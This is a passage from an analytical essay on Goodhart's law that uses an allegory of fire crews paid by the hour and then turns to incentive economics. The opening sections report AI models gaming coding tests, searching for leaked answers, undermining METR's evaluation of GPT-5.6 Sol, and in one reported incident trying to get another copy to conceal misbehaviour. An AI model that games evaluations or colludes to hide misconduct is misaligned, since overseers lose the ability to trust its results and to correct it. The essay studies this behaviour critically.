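Cheating has not become universal as models have improved. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found cheating rates from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two Claude models also solved more than 86% of the tasks, so they did not avoid cheating by giving up.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents (models that carry out longer programming jobs by themselves) a task description and a set of visible tests, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features in realistic ways. The leading agents all scored about as high as possible on the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. In *ImpossibleBench*, by contrast, more capable models generally cheated more.

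The two results are compatible because they come from different measures. An agent can fail the hidden tests by writing code that only satisfies the visible ones, or by trying honestly and making mistakes when features interact. Weaker models make more of these honest mistakes, whereas passing an impossible test takes some ingenuity.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested models on new problems in an environment where the answers could not leak, so looking for them could not succeed. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments where answers did leak. METR similarly found that o3 sometimes tried to read answers that didn't exist. These attempts suggest a habit carried over from training, but they don't prove it, because a model that can reason about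 its situation might also look in case an answer is there.

### A time horizon of 11 hours, or 270

Cheating can make a test result almost meaningless. METR summarises a model's ability by its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way (METR, 2026).

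| How METR treats cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The way cheating is counted can greatly change a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate crosses 50%. Suppose a model faces ten very long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the four tasks are left out and 70% if cheating counts as success. The same ten runs could therefore put the time horizon below, at or above the length of these tasks.

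None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success assumes it could. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which were already scarce. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, only five of the 228 tasks in the collection were meant to take 16 hours or more.

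METR considers none of the figures robust. It relied instead on other test results from OpenAI and on the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so open, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. But the number of detected cases is itself only a proxy for honest work. If developers train a model to lower that number, it may fall because the model cheats less or because it cheats less visibly. METR therefore says it could become more worried if future models showed much less of this behaviour.

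It has also worried since 2025 about what else such training might strengthen. An honest model scores lower wherever cheating raises the score, so training may favour models that are willing to deceive in other ways. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. The same model also cheats, but this does not show that learning to cheat caused the concealment.

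### How far the firemen resemble a trained model

How often firemen or models game a measure depends on what honest work offers them as well as on the reward. A fire crew with a modest conscience delays at a burning shed but not at a burning house, and models seem to cheat most where honest work is hardest.

Wages and training rewards work differently, however. A fireman wants his roubles to buy things such as food, and he stays much the same man whether the city pays him by the hour or by the month. A model's reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the model's weights, so the reward changes the model itself rather than giving it something to spend.

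Whether a fire crew delays for money or was selected for being slow matters most when the reward stops. A crew that was delaying for money can then speed up. METR notes that a model receives no reward for its score in an evaluation, yet o3 cheated anyway. In this respect a trained model is more like a crew selected for being slow.

METR's human testers were in a position closer to the firemen's, and their behavior makes gaming the criterion look less inevitable. They knew the criterion and could earn more by raising their scores, but hardly any of them cheated the way o3 did. Presumably they cared somewhat about honesty or their reputations, as the fire crew cared about damage. A model has such restraint only if its training produced it, and the same training may have rewarded the opposite. It is unsettled whether any model has motives in the sense that a fireman does, but none of these experiments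 depends on the answer.

Models also vary more than the firemen in the story in how much they know about the rule. Gao and colleagues' models adapted to a proxy that nobody described to them. The models in ImpossibleBench could usually read the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the environment in which METR was evaluating it, which is more like a fire crew wondering whether the inspector will attend today's fire.

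### The case for limiting optimisation

*Take Goodhart Seriously* goes much further, arguing from five premises that there should be a principled limit on how hard developers optimise general-purpose AI systems.

The first is that training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective. The model can represent only some of the possible solutions, it learns from limited data, and the training algorithm stops before finding the best solution it could. Each of these limits introduces an error, and in practice none of the three errors is zero. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish how large the errors are. Not all of them are harmful either. The paper itself proposes stopping training early, which is one source of the third error, as a way to keep systems safe.

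The second premise is that the objective never matches what the developers want, because nobody can write down all of a person's preferences as a formula. A reward model learned from people's choices is also only an approximation. According to the paper, even one person's preferences may be inconsistent. That strengthens this premise but weakens the next, which treats the developers' goal as a single quantity that can rise and fall.

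The third premise, that strong optimisation will plausibly turn such a mismatch into serious harm, relies on the earlier results about heavy-tailed errors. According to the paper, the errors are unlikely to have a thinner tail than the goal, since a system can go wrong in many ways that its objective ignores. But the theorems cover particular families of distributions, and real training does not simply pick the highest scorers from a fixed collection of models. Heavy tails alone also need not push the goal below average. The step from "we can't rule this out" to "this is a plausible default" is a judgement, and someone impressed by how well ordinary training has worked so far could reasonably disagree.

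Fourth, nobody can find the breaking point in advance, because that would require a mathematical description of the goal. The experiments with gold models are a partial answer. Gao and colleagues predicted results well beyond their original data, and Aouad and colleagues tie the safe amount of optimisation to the amount of preference data, but in both cases another model supplied the goal. Developers could also do without a prediction by testing the system during training and stopping when people judge it to be getting worse. This works only while the tests still show what the system is like, and METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol shows how a capable model can undermine them.

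Under the fifth premise, systems that pursue goals over long periods would find some things useful for almost any goal, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. A system with a slightly wrong goal would then have a reason to resist correction, and people might permanently lose control of it, so stopping after things go wrong might be too late. The paper cites controlled experiments in which models have already shown early forms of such behaviour. It also cites philosophers, including David Thorstad, who dispute that this tendency is inevitable. Someone who accepts the other four premises but rejects this one can still think developers could repair the damage, as the Soviet authorities eventually did after the meat scandal in Ryazan.

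Even if all five premises hold, they don't determine where the limit should be. If nobody can locate the breaking point, nobody can know whether a given limit falls safely before it. The paper suggests stopping early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the size and flexibility of models so that they can't be optimised further. A lower limit would make training less likely to pass the breaking point, but it would also give up more of the benefits of a better system, and the paper does not weigh this trade-off. On the invented curve, stopping at d = 1 instead of 2.5 would give up 0.45 of a possible 1.25 points. That loss is worth accepting if the alternative is losing control of the system, but not if the worst that can happen is a padded answer.

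## How to reward work when the measure is imperfect

No measure is perfect, so a fire chief has to decide whether to pay firemen by a flawed one, and how much. Economists have worked out the best size of reward in some simple cases. It depends less on how closely the measure followed the goal in the past than on what the reward leads people to do.

### The best rate for a flawed measure

*Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) sets out a model in which an agent does a₁ units of one task and a₂ units of another. The goal is f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, where f₁ and f₂ are what a unit of each task is worth to the principal. The measure is g₁a₁ + g₂a₂. The agent's disutility from the work is (a₁² + a₂²)/2, and he receives a salary plus b roubles for each unit of the measure. Luck also affects the goal and the measure, but we can leave it out because the agent doesn't mind risk.

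Another unit of the first task earns the agent bg₁ and costs him a₁ in effort, so he stops at a₁ = bg₁. In the same way, a₂ = bg₂. The principal wants the largest surplus, which is the goal minus the cost of the effort, because the agent's pay has to make up for that effort. Putting in the agent's choices gives

surplus = b(f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) − b²(g₁² + g₂²)/2

Write f·g for the first bracket and |g|² for the second. As b rises, the surplus changes at a rate of f·g − b|g|², which reaches zero at the best rate:

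b = (f·g)/|g|²

Suppose a unit of drills and a unit of chimney inspections are each worth 1 rouble to a city, but the city can count only the drills. Then f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0), and the best rate is 1 rouble.

| Rate per drill | Drills | Inspections | Value to the city | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
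| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 |

If the city could count both tasks and paid 1 rouble for each, the crew would do one unit of both. That would be worth 2, cost 1 and leave a surplus of 1. Rewarding only drills achieves half that surplus, which is better than rewarding nothing. But at twice the best rate the surplus always returns to zero, and above that the reward does more harm than good.

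Gibbons separates the formula into scaling and alignment. Scaling only corrects for units. If each drill added ten points instead of one, the best rate per point would be a tenth as high. Alignment is how closely the measure weights the tasks in proportion to their value. If f and g are drawn as arrows at an angle θ, the best rate achieves cos²θ of the possible surplus. In the example the angle is 45°, so the share is one half. If only drills are valuable but the measure also counts polishing the engine, the share is still one half, though the best rate is only 0.5.

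A measure can correlate well with the goal and still be poorly aligned with it. Gibbons gives the example of a division's accounting earnings and the company's share price. Both rise and fall with the business cycle, so they may correlate closely, but a manager paid on earnings has no reason to make investments that only the share price reflects.

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes measures by how much they distort effort and how much risk they bring. If the agent dislikes risk, the best rate is lower because he needs compensation for the luck in his pay. The usual adjustment replaces |g|² in the formula with |g|² + rσ², where r is his risk aversion and σ² is the variance of the luck in the measure. If rσ² is 1, the best rate for drills falls from 1 rouble to 50 kopecks, and the surplus falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

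If the measure is hours at a fire, then in suitable units hurrying adds 1 to the goal and takes 1 off the hours, so f = 1, g = −1 and the best rate is −1. This means the city should charge the crew for each hour. Any positive rate makes the crew deliberately slow down, and is worse than paying nothing for hours.

Firemen can also use extra time well, for example by checking the roof for embers. If these checks are worth as much as hurrying, then f = (1, 1), g = (−1, 1) and the best rate is zero, because paying for hours discourages one useful task as much as it encourages the other. The best rate is positive only if the extra hours do more good than harm, which is not the case at a burning house.

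### When one task takes time from another

In Gibbons's model, paying for drills does not reduce inspections, because the crew wasn't doing any and the two tasks don't compete for its time. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, drop both assumptions. Their agents do some work without being paid extra for it, and a stronger reward for one task can draw effort away from another. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on students' scores on a test of basic skills may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't cover.

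Suppose a fire crew on a salary already inspects some chimneys, up to the point where another inspection would begin to feel like a burden. The city then starts paying b roubles per drill, and for each extra drill the crew does c fewer inspections. The crew adds drills until one more would take b roubles' worth of effort. That drill is worth 1 rouble to the city, but it takes b roubles' worth of effort and displaces c roubles' worth of inspections. Skipping those inspections saves the crew almost no effort, so the net gain from the drill is 1 − b − c. More drills are worthwhile as long as this is positive, which makes the best rate 1 − c.

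If drills and inspections don't compete, c is zero and the best rate is 1 rouble, as before. If each extra drill displaces half an inspection, the best rate is 50 kopecks, and if it displaces a whole one, the city should pay nothing for drills. This is true even if the city can count drills perfectly. If drilling makes inspections easier, c is negative and the city should pay more for each drill than it is worth by itself.

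Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not his attention to detail, and without that attention the job is worth nothing. The builder will work up to a certain amount without extra pay and doesn't mind how he divides that time, so on a fixed fee he divides it as the owner asks. Any bonus for punctuality makes him put all his effort into finishing on time. The best contract with a constant bonus rate therefore sets that rate at zero and pays only a fixed fee.

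The result depends on people doing some work with no marginal reward. If a crew never inspects chimneys without extra pay, a reward for drills can't reduce inspections, and the best rate goes back up to 1 rouble. A strong reward for the measured task is therefore safest where people would neglect the unmeasured one anyway. But if the unmeasured work is essential, as in the renovation, and the builder won't do any of it without extra pay, neither a fixed fee nor a bonus for punctuality will help, and the owner has to find a better measure or a builder who will do the work without extra pay.

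The assumption often seems to hold at least partly. Shearer's tree planters kept planting on fixed wages, and North Carolina's lawyers kept working on flat fees. These people also had jobs or reputations to lose, so we can't attribute all their effort to enjoyment of the work. Salaried agents may also have a favourite task, and if so they won't divide their time exactly as the principal asks.

Evidence from business fits the theory but doesn't test it directly. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a study of electronics firms that used their own sales staff in some districts and independent agents in others. The best predictor that a firm would use its own staff was difficulty in measuring each person's sales. At fast-food chains, franchise holders kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no bonus for sales or profit. Franchise holders also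 benefit if the restaurant keeps its value, so they have a reason to look after it as well as to sell. But franchise holders and managers may also differ in other ways.

An employer can divide the work differently instead of weakening the reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when two workers share many small tasks, one should get the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other should get the rest. The employer can then reward the first worker strongly without leading him to neglect anything that isn't measured. A city could pay one man for each hydrant he tests and pay another a salary to advise householders about fire safety. This doesn't help when one person has to do both parts at once, as in fighting a fire both quickly and carefully.

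An employer can also choose people who care about what it can't measure. Chaigneau (2026) argues that firms should hire managers biased towards the poorly measured parts of the job, because strong rewards for the well-measured parts will then do less harm. This might explain why some companies that say they care about the environment hire a chief executive who cares about it too, but hardly pay him for environmental results. The argument is theoretical, and applicants have a reason to pretend to care.

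### Adding more measures

A second measure helps most if it captures something the first one misses. If the city in the first example could also count inspections, it could pay 1 rouble for each task and get the whole surplus of 1. A second, more precise count of drills would not help in that model.

Two measures with opposite faults can also correct each other. In *On the Optimal Compensation of a Socialist Manager* (1972), Domar considered what would happen if Soviet planners let factory managers set their own prices. A manager paid on profit alone would charge too much and make too little, like any monopolist, while one paid on sales alone would make too much. Domar therefore proposed basing managers' pay on both profit and sales.

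Suppose a 1% price cut raises the quantity sold by 4%. To sell one more unit at 1 rouble, the manager has to lower the price of all his other units slightly, so his revenue rises by only 75 kopecks. If his bonus is 3% of profit plus 1% of sales, it rises by 4% of that extra revenue, or 3 kopecks, and falls by 3% of the unit's cost. So he will make another unit whenever it costs less than its price of 1 rouble, which is what the planner wants.

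Domar foresaw two ways for managers to adapt. They could raise their sales by selling goods to each other on paper. If the planner kept adjusting the weights, they could also hold back in the hope of better weights later, much as Soviet directors hid their capacity from the planners. The planner would also need to know how customers respond to prices. Domar gives no data from a factory that tried the scheme.

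Manheim recommends using several measures partly because any single measure leaves something out. If reading and arithmetic each count for half of a school's score, art and science count for nothing, and even a rough measure of them may help. But each new measure costs money, makes the rule harder to follow and can itself be gamed. Adding measures gives little protection if the same trick works on all of them. A teacher who changes her pupils' answers can do so in science as easily as in arithmetic. Manheim supports these points with reasoning and examples rather than trials comparing one measure with several.

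### Chance and judgement

A principal with several measures can choose at random which one to reward. Like the fire crew's coin toss, this encourages workers to balance their tasks, but it adds risk. It doesn't stop them from neglecting a task that none of the measures covers. Manheim adds that workers may find the rule confusing, and that random weights reflect the goal less well than carefully chosen ones.

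Randomization also lets the principal learn which rule works best. A city that assigns different weights to different crews by lot can compare their results, which could produce the evidence that most of these remedies lack.

The principal can also decide which measures to count after the work is done, rather than choosing them at random. If the chief sees that a crew has held 40 drills of five minutes each, he can ignore the drill count that year. Crews that expect this have less reason to inflate the count. But the reward comes later, and the chief can use his discretion to help his friends. Manheim therefore suggests leaving only part of the rule open, such as the weight given to each measure, and giving the decision to someone with no stake in it.

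The principal can also rely on judgement alone. Prendergast (1999) notes that many employers avoid explicit formulas and reward people at their own discretion. Gibbons reports that at Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer famous for its piece rates, about half of a worker's pay was a bonus based on the supervisor's judgement of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. He also cites a study by Hayes and Schaefer, which found that later results could be partly predicted from changes in chief executives' salary and bonus that current results didn't explain. Boards of directors therefore seem to know things about their executives that the usual measures miss, though the study doesn't show that rewarding executives for those things improved anyone's work.

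People who are judged try to please the judge. Manheim mentions workers who flatter colleagues or try to look busy, and who may undermine each other when they compete for a fixed sum. Assessments also take up working time.

A bonus based on judgment is also hard to enforce in court, so workers have to trust the employer to pay it. Suppose a city could save 100 roubles by withholding this year's bonus, but the crew would then stop trying, which would cost the city 30 roubles every year, starting next year. At an interest rate of 10%, that future loss is equivalent to losing 300 roubles today, so the city pays the bonus. A mayor who expects to leave office in a year might withhold it, because most of the loss would come after that.

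### Penalties and weaker rewards

Another remedy is to keep the reward but penalise bad work, as Safelite did when it made fitters replace faulty windscreens unpaid. A penalty brings the measure closer to the goal, because workers no longer gain from hasty work. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that manufacturers who use piece rates often check quality carefully. Such checks may be why Shearer's tree planters planted no worse on piece rates.

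Penalties work only if someone notices the fault and traces it to the right person. If embers flare up a day after a crew has left, the cause may be carelessness or the wind. Workers may also hide faults or avoid difficult jobs, and some bad work doesn't look faulty. Sears, an American retailer, paid its car mechanics a commission based on the profit from repairs that customers authorised, and they talked customers into repairs the cars didn't need. A check of the finished repairs might have found nothing wrong. Sears abolished the commission in 1992.

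A principal who can't improve the measure can weaken the reward. People will then put less effort into the measured task, but they will also do less damage to everything else. A lower rate per unit reduces the incentive to do more at every level of output, whereas a fixed bonus for reaching a threshold, like the Soviet directors', matters most to people close to it. Gibbons cites several studies in which people behaved differently depending on how close they were to a quota or ceiling.

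Manheim sees some value in thresholds, because they don't push people towards extremes. A salesman who has reached his target has less reason to harass customers. But thresholds can lead to complacency, and a limit can become a target. Manheim cites the suggestion that after regulators capped airline crews' hours, airlines scheduled crews as close to the cap as possible, and some may have ended up working longer than before.

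A manager can reduce the reward to zero and use the measure only for information. A fire chief can use response times to find out which crew should train the others, but he then has to resist using the same figures to set pay. According to Manheim, England introduced a phonics test to find children who needed help with reading, but it soon became a way of judging schools.

### The dispute over strong rewards in public services

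Weisbrod (2025) argues in *Why Strong Rewards in Government and Nonprofit Programs Don't Work* that the public sector should make more use of weak rewards. Public services tend to have several goals, some of which are expensive to measure, and providers usually know more about a service's quality than those who pay for it. A strong reward therefore encourages providers to concentrate on what counts toward the reward and to misreport the rest. In El Paso, for example, a school superintendent went to prison after removing weak pupils from classes to raise the district's average scores.

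Weisbrod's main example of a weak reward is the pay of American federal judges. They serve for life, and all judges at the same level of court receive the same salary, however well they judge. Weisbrod infers that this system is probably efficient because it has survived since 1789. But fixed pay also stops politicians from rewarding judges for convenient rulings, which would be a good reason to keep it even if someone could measure good judging perfectly.

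The paper's title overstates its argument. Weisbrod accepts that performance pay sometimes works well, especially where output is easy to measure, as in apple picking, and that weak rewards give people less reason to be productive. The paper's cases are mostly known failures, so they can't show how often strong rewards fail, and some aren't clearly failures. The Provena hospital in Illinois, for example, had to show that it gave enough free care to the poor to justify its exemption from property tax. Weisbrod warns that hospitals could exaggerate because they reported their own figures, but the case doesn't show that Provena did. It reported $831,724 of free care, less than its tax bill of nearly $1.1 million, and lost its exemption.

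Contrary to another of Weisbrod's claims, it is not always inefficient to reward what we can measure well and ignore the rest. In the drills example, paying for drills alone achieved half the possible surplus. Even when drills compete with inspections, the best rate per drill is positive unless each extra drill displaces at least one inspection. In a public service, the benefits of rewards can also outweigh some gaming. The English emergency target led doctors to order extra tests, but deaths fell among the patients it affected.

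Weisbrod is right that weak rewards are safer when people keep the records their own pay depends on. In many cases, though, it would be better to have someone else keep the records. A school district that has an outsider collect and mark its tests can keep a moderate reward for good scores. Strong rewards make most sense where others record the results and the reward draws little effort away from unmeasured work. Few public services fully meet both conditions, so for most of them I expect modest rewards to work better than strong ones or none.

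### A pay rule for the firemen

The city in the firemen's story should pay its crews a salary by the shift, plus a small yearly bonus for promptness, which an outside inspector judges. Pay should not rise with hours spent at a fire, and the next shift should take over any fire that runs late.

If the crew were charged for each hour instead, as the formula seems to favour, it would lose money on a burning warehouse through no fault of its own, since the size of a fire depends mostly on luck. It would also have a reason to leave before the embers were cold.

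A salary alone removes the reward for delay, but the crew may still work slowly. In the earlier example, a salaried crew took three hours over a two-hour fire, and the extra hour did 50 roubles of damage. Suppose 1 rouble a fire would just compensate the crew for working at full effort, and it attends twenty fires a year. At the end of the year, the city picks two of them at random. The inspector studies the alarm times, the ruins and the neighbours' accounts, and awards the crew 20 roubles for each of the two that he thinks it fought promptly.

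The inspector will make mistakes. Suppose he reviews one fire in ten and approves 80% of the prompt jobs he reviews and 20% of the slow ones. Hurrying then raises the crew's chance of approval by 60 percentage points if he reviews that fire. With a bonus of 20 roubles for each approved job, the expected gain from hurrying is 0.1 × 0.6 × 20, or 1.20 roubles per fire, which is just enough to make it worthwhile. Hurrying prevents about 1,000 roubles of damage a year, and the crew's yearly bonus can't exceed 40 roubles. If the Mykolaiv wages are monthly, that maximum is about 1.4% of the yearly pay of an eleven-man crew. Because the inspector always reviews two fires, the crew gains nothing by starting more.

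The bonus can be this small because it only has to outweigh a little discomfort. A crew that gave the damage slightly more than 2% weight would hurry without a bonus. If hurrying were ten times as unpleasant, the bonus would have to be ten times as large, and the temptation to cheat would grow with it. The men also have to set their pace together, or follow a captain who sets it, because each receives only a small share of the bonus.

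The weak point of this rule is the inspector. His honest mistakes only make the bonus a little more expensive, but if a bottle of vodka improves his verdict as much as an hour of hard work does, the bonus will reward bribery. The city could bring inspectors from other towns, or ask the state insurer to provide them, since the insurer gains when fires destroy less and would not be paying the bonus. But an insurer's inspector may care less about uninsured huts, and in a small town any regular visitor may become the captain's friend. A city that can't find an inspector it trusts should drop the bonus and pay only the salary. The firemen would still slack somewhat, but this would harm the city much less than the delays under hourly pay.
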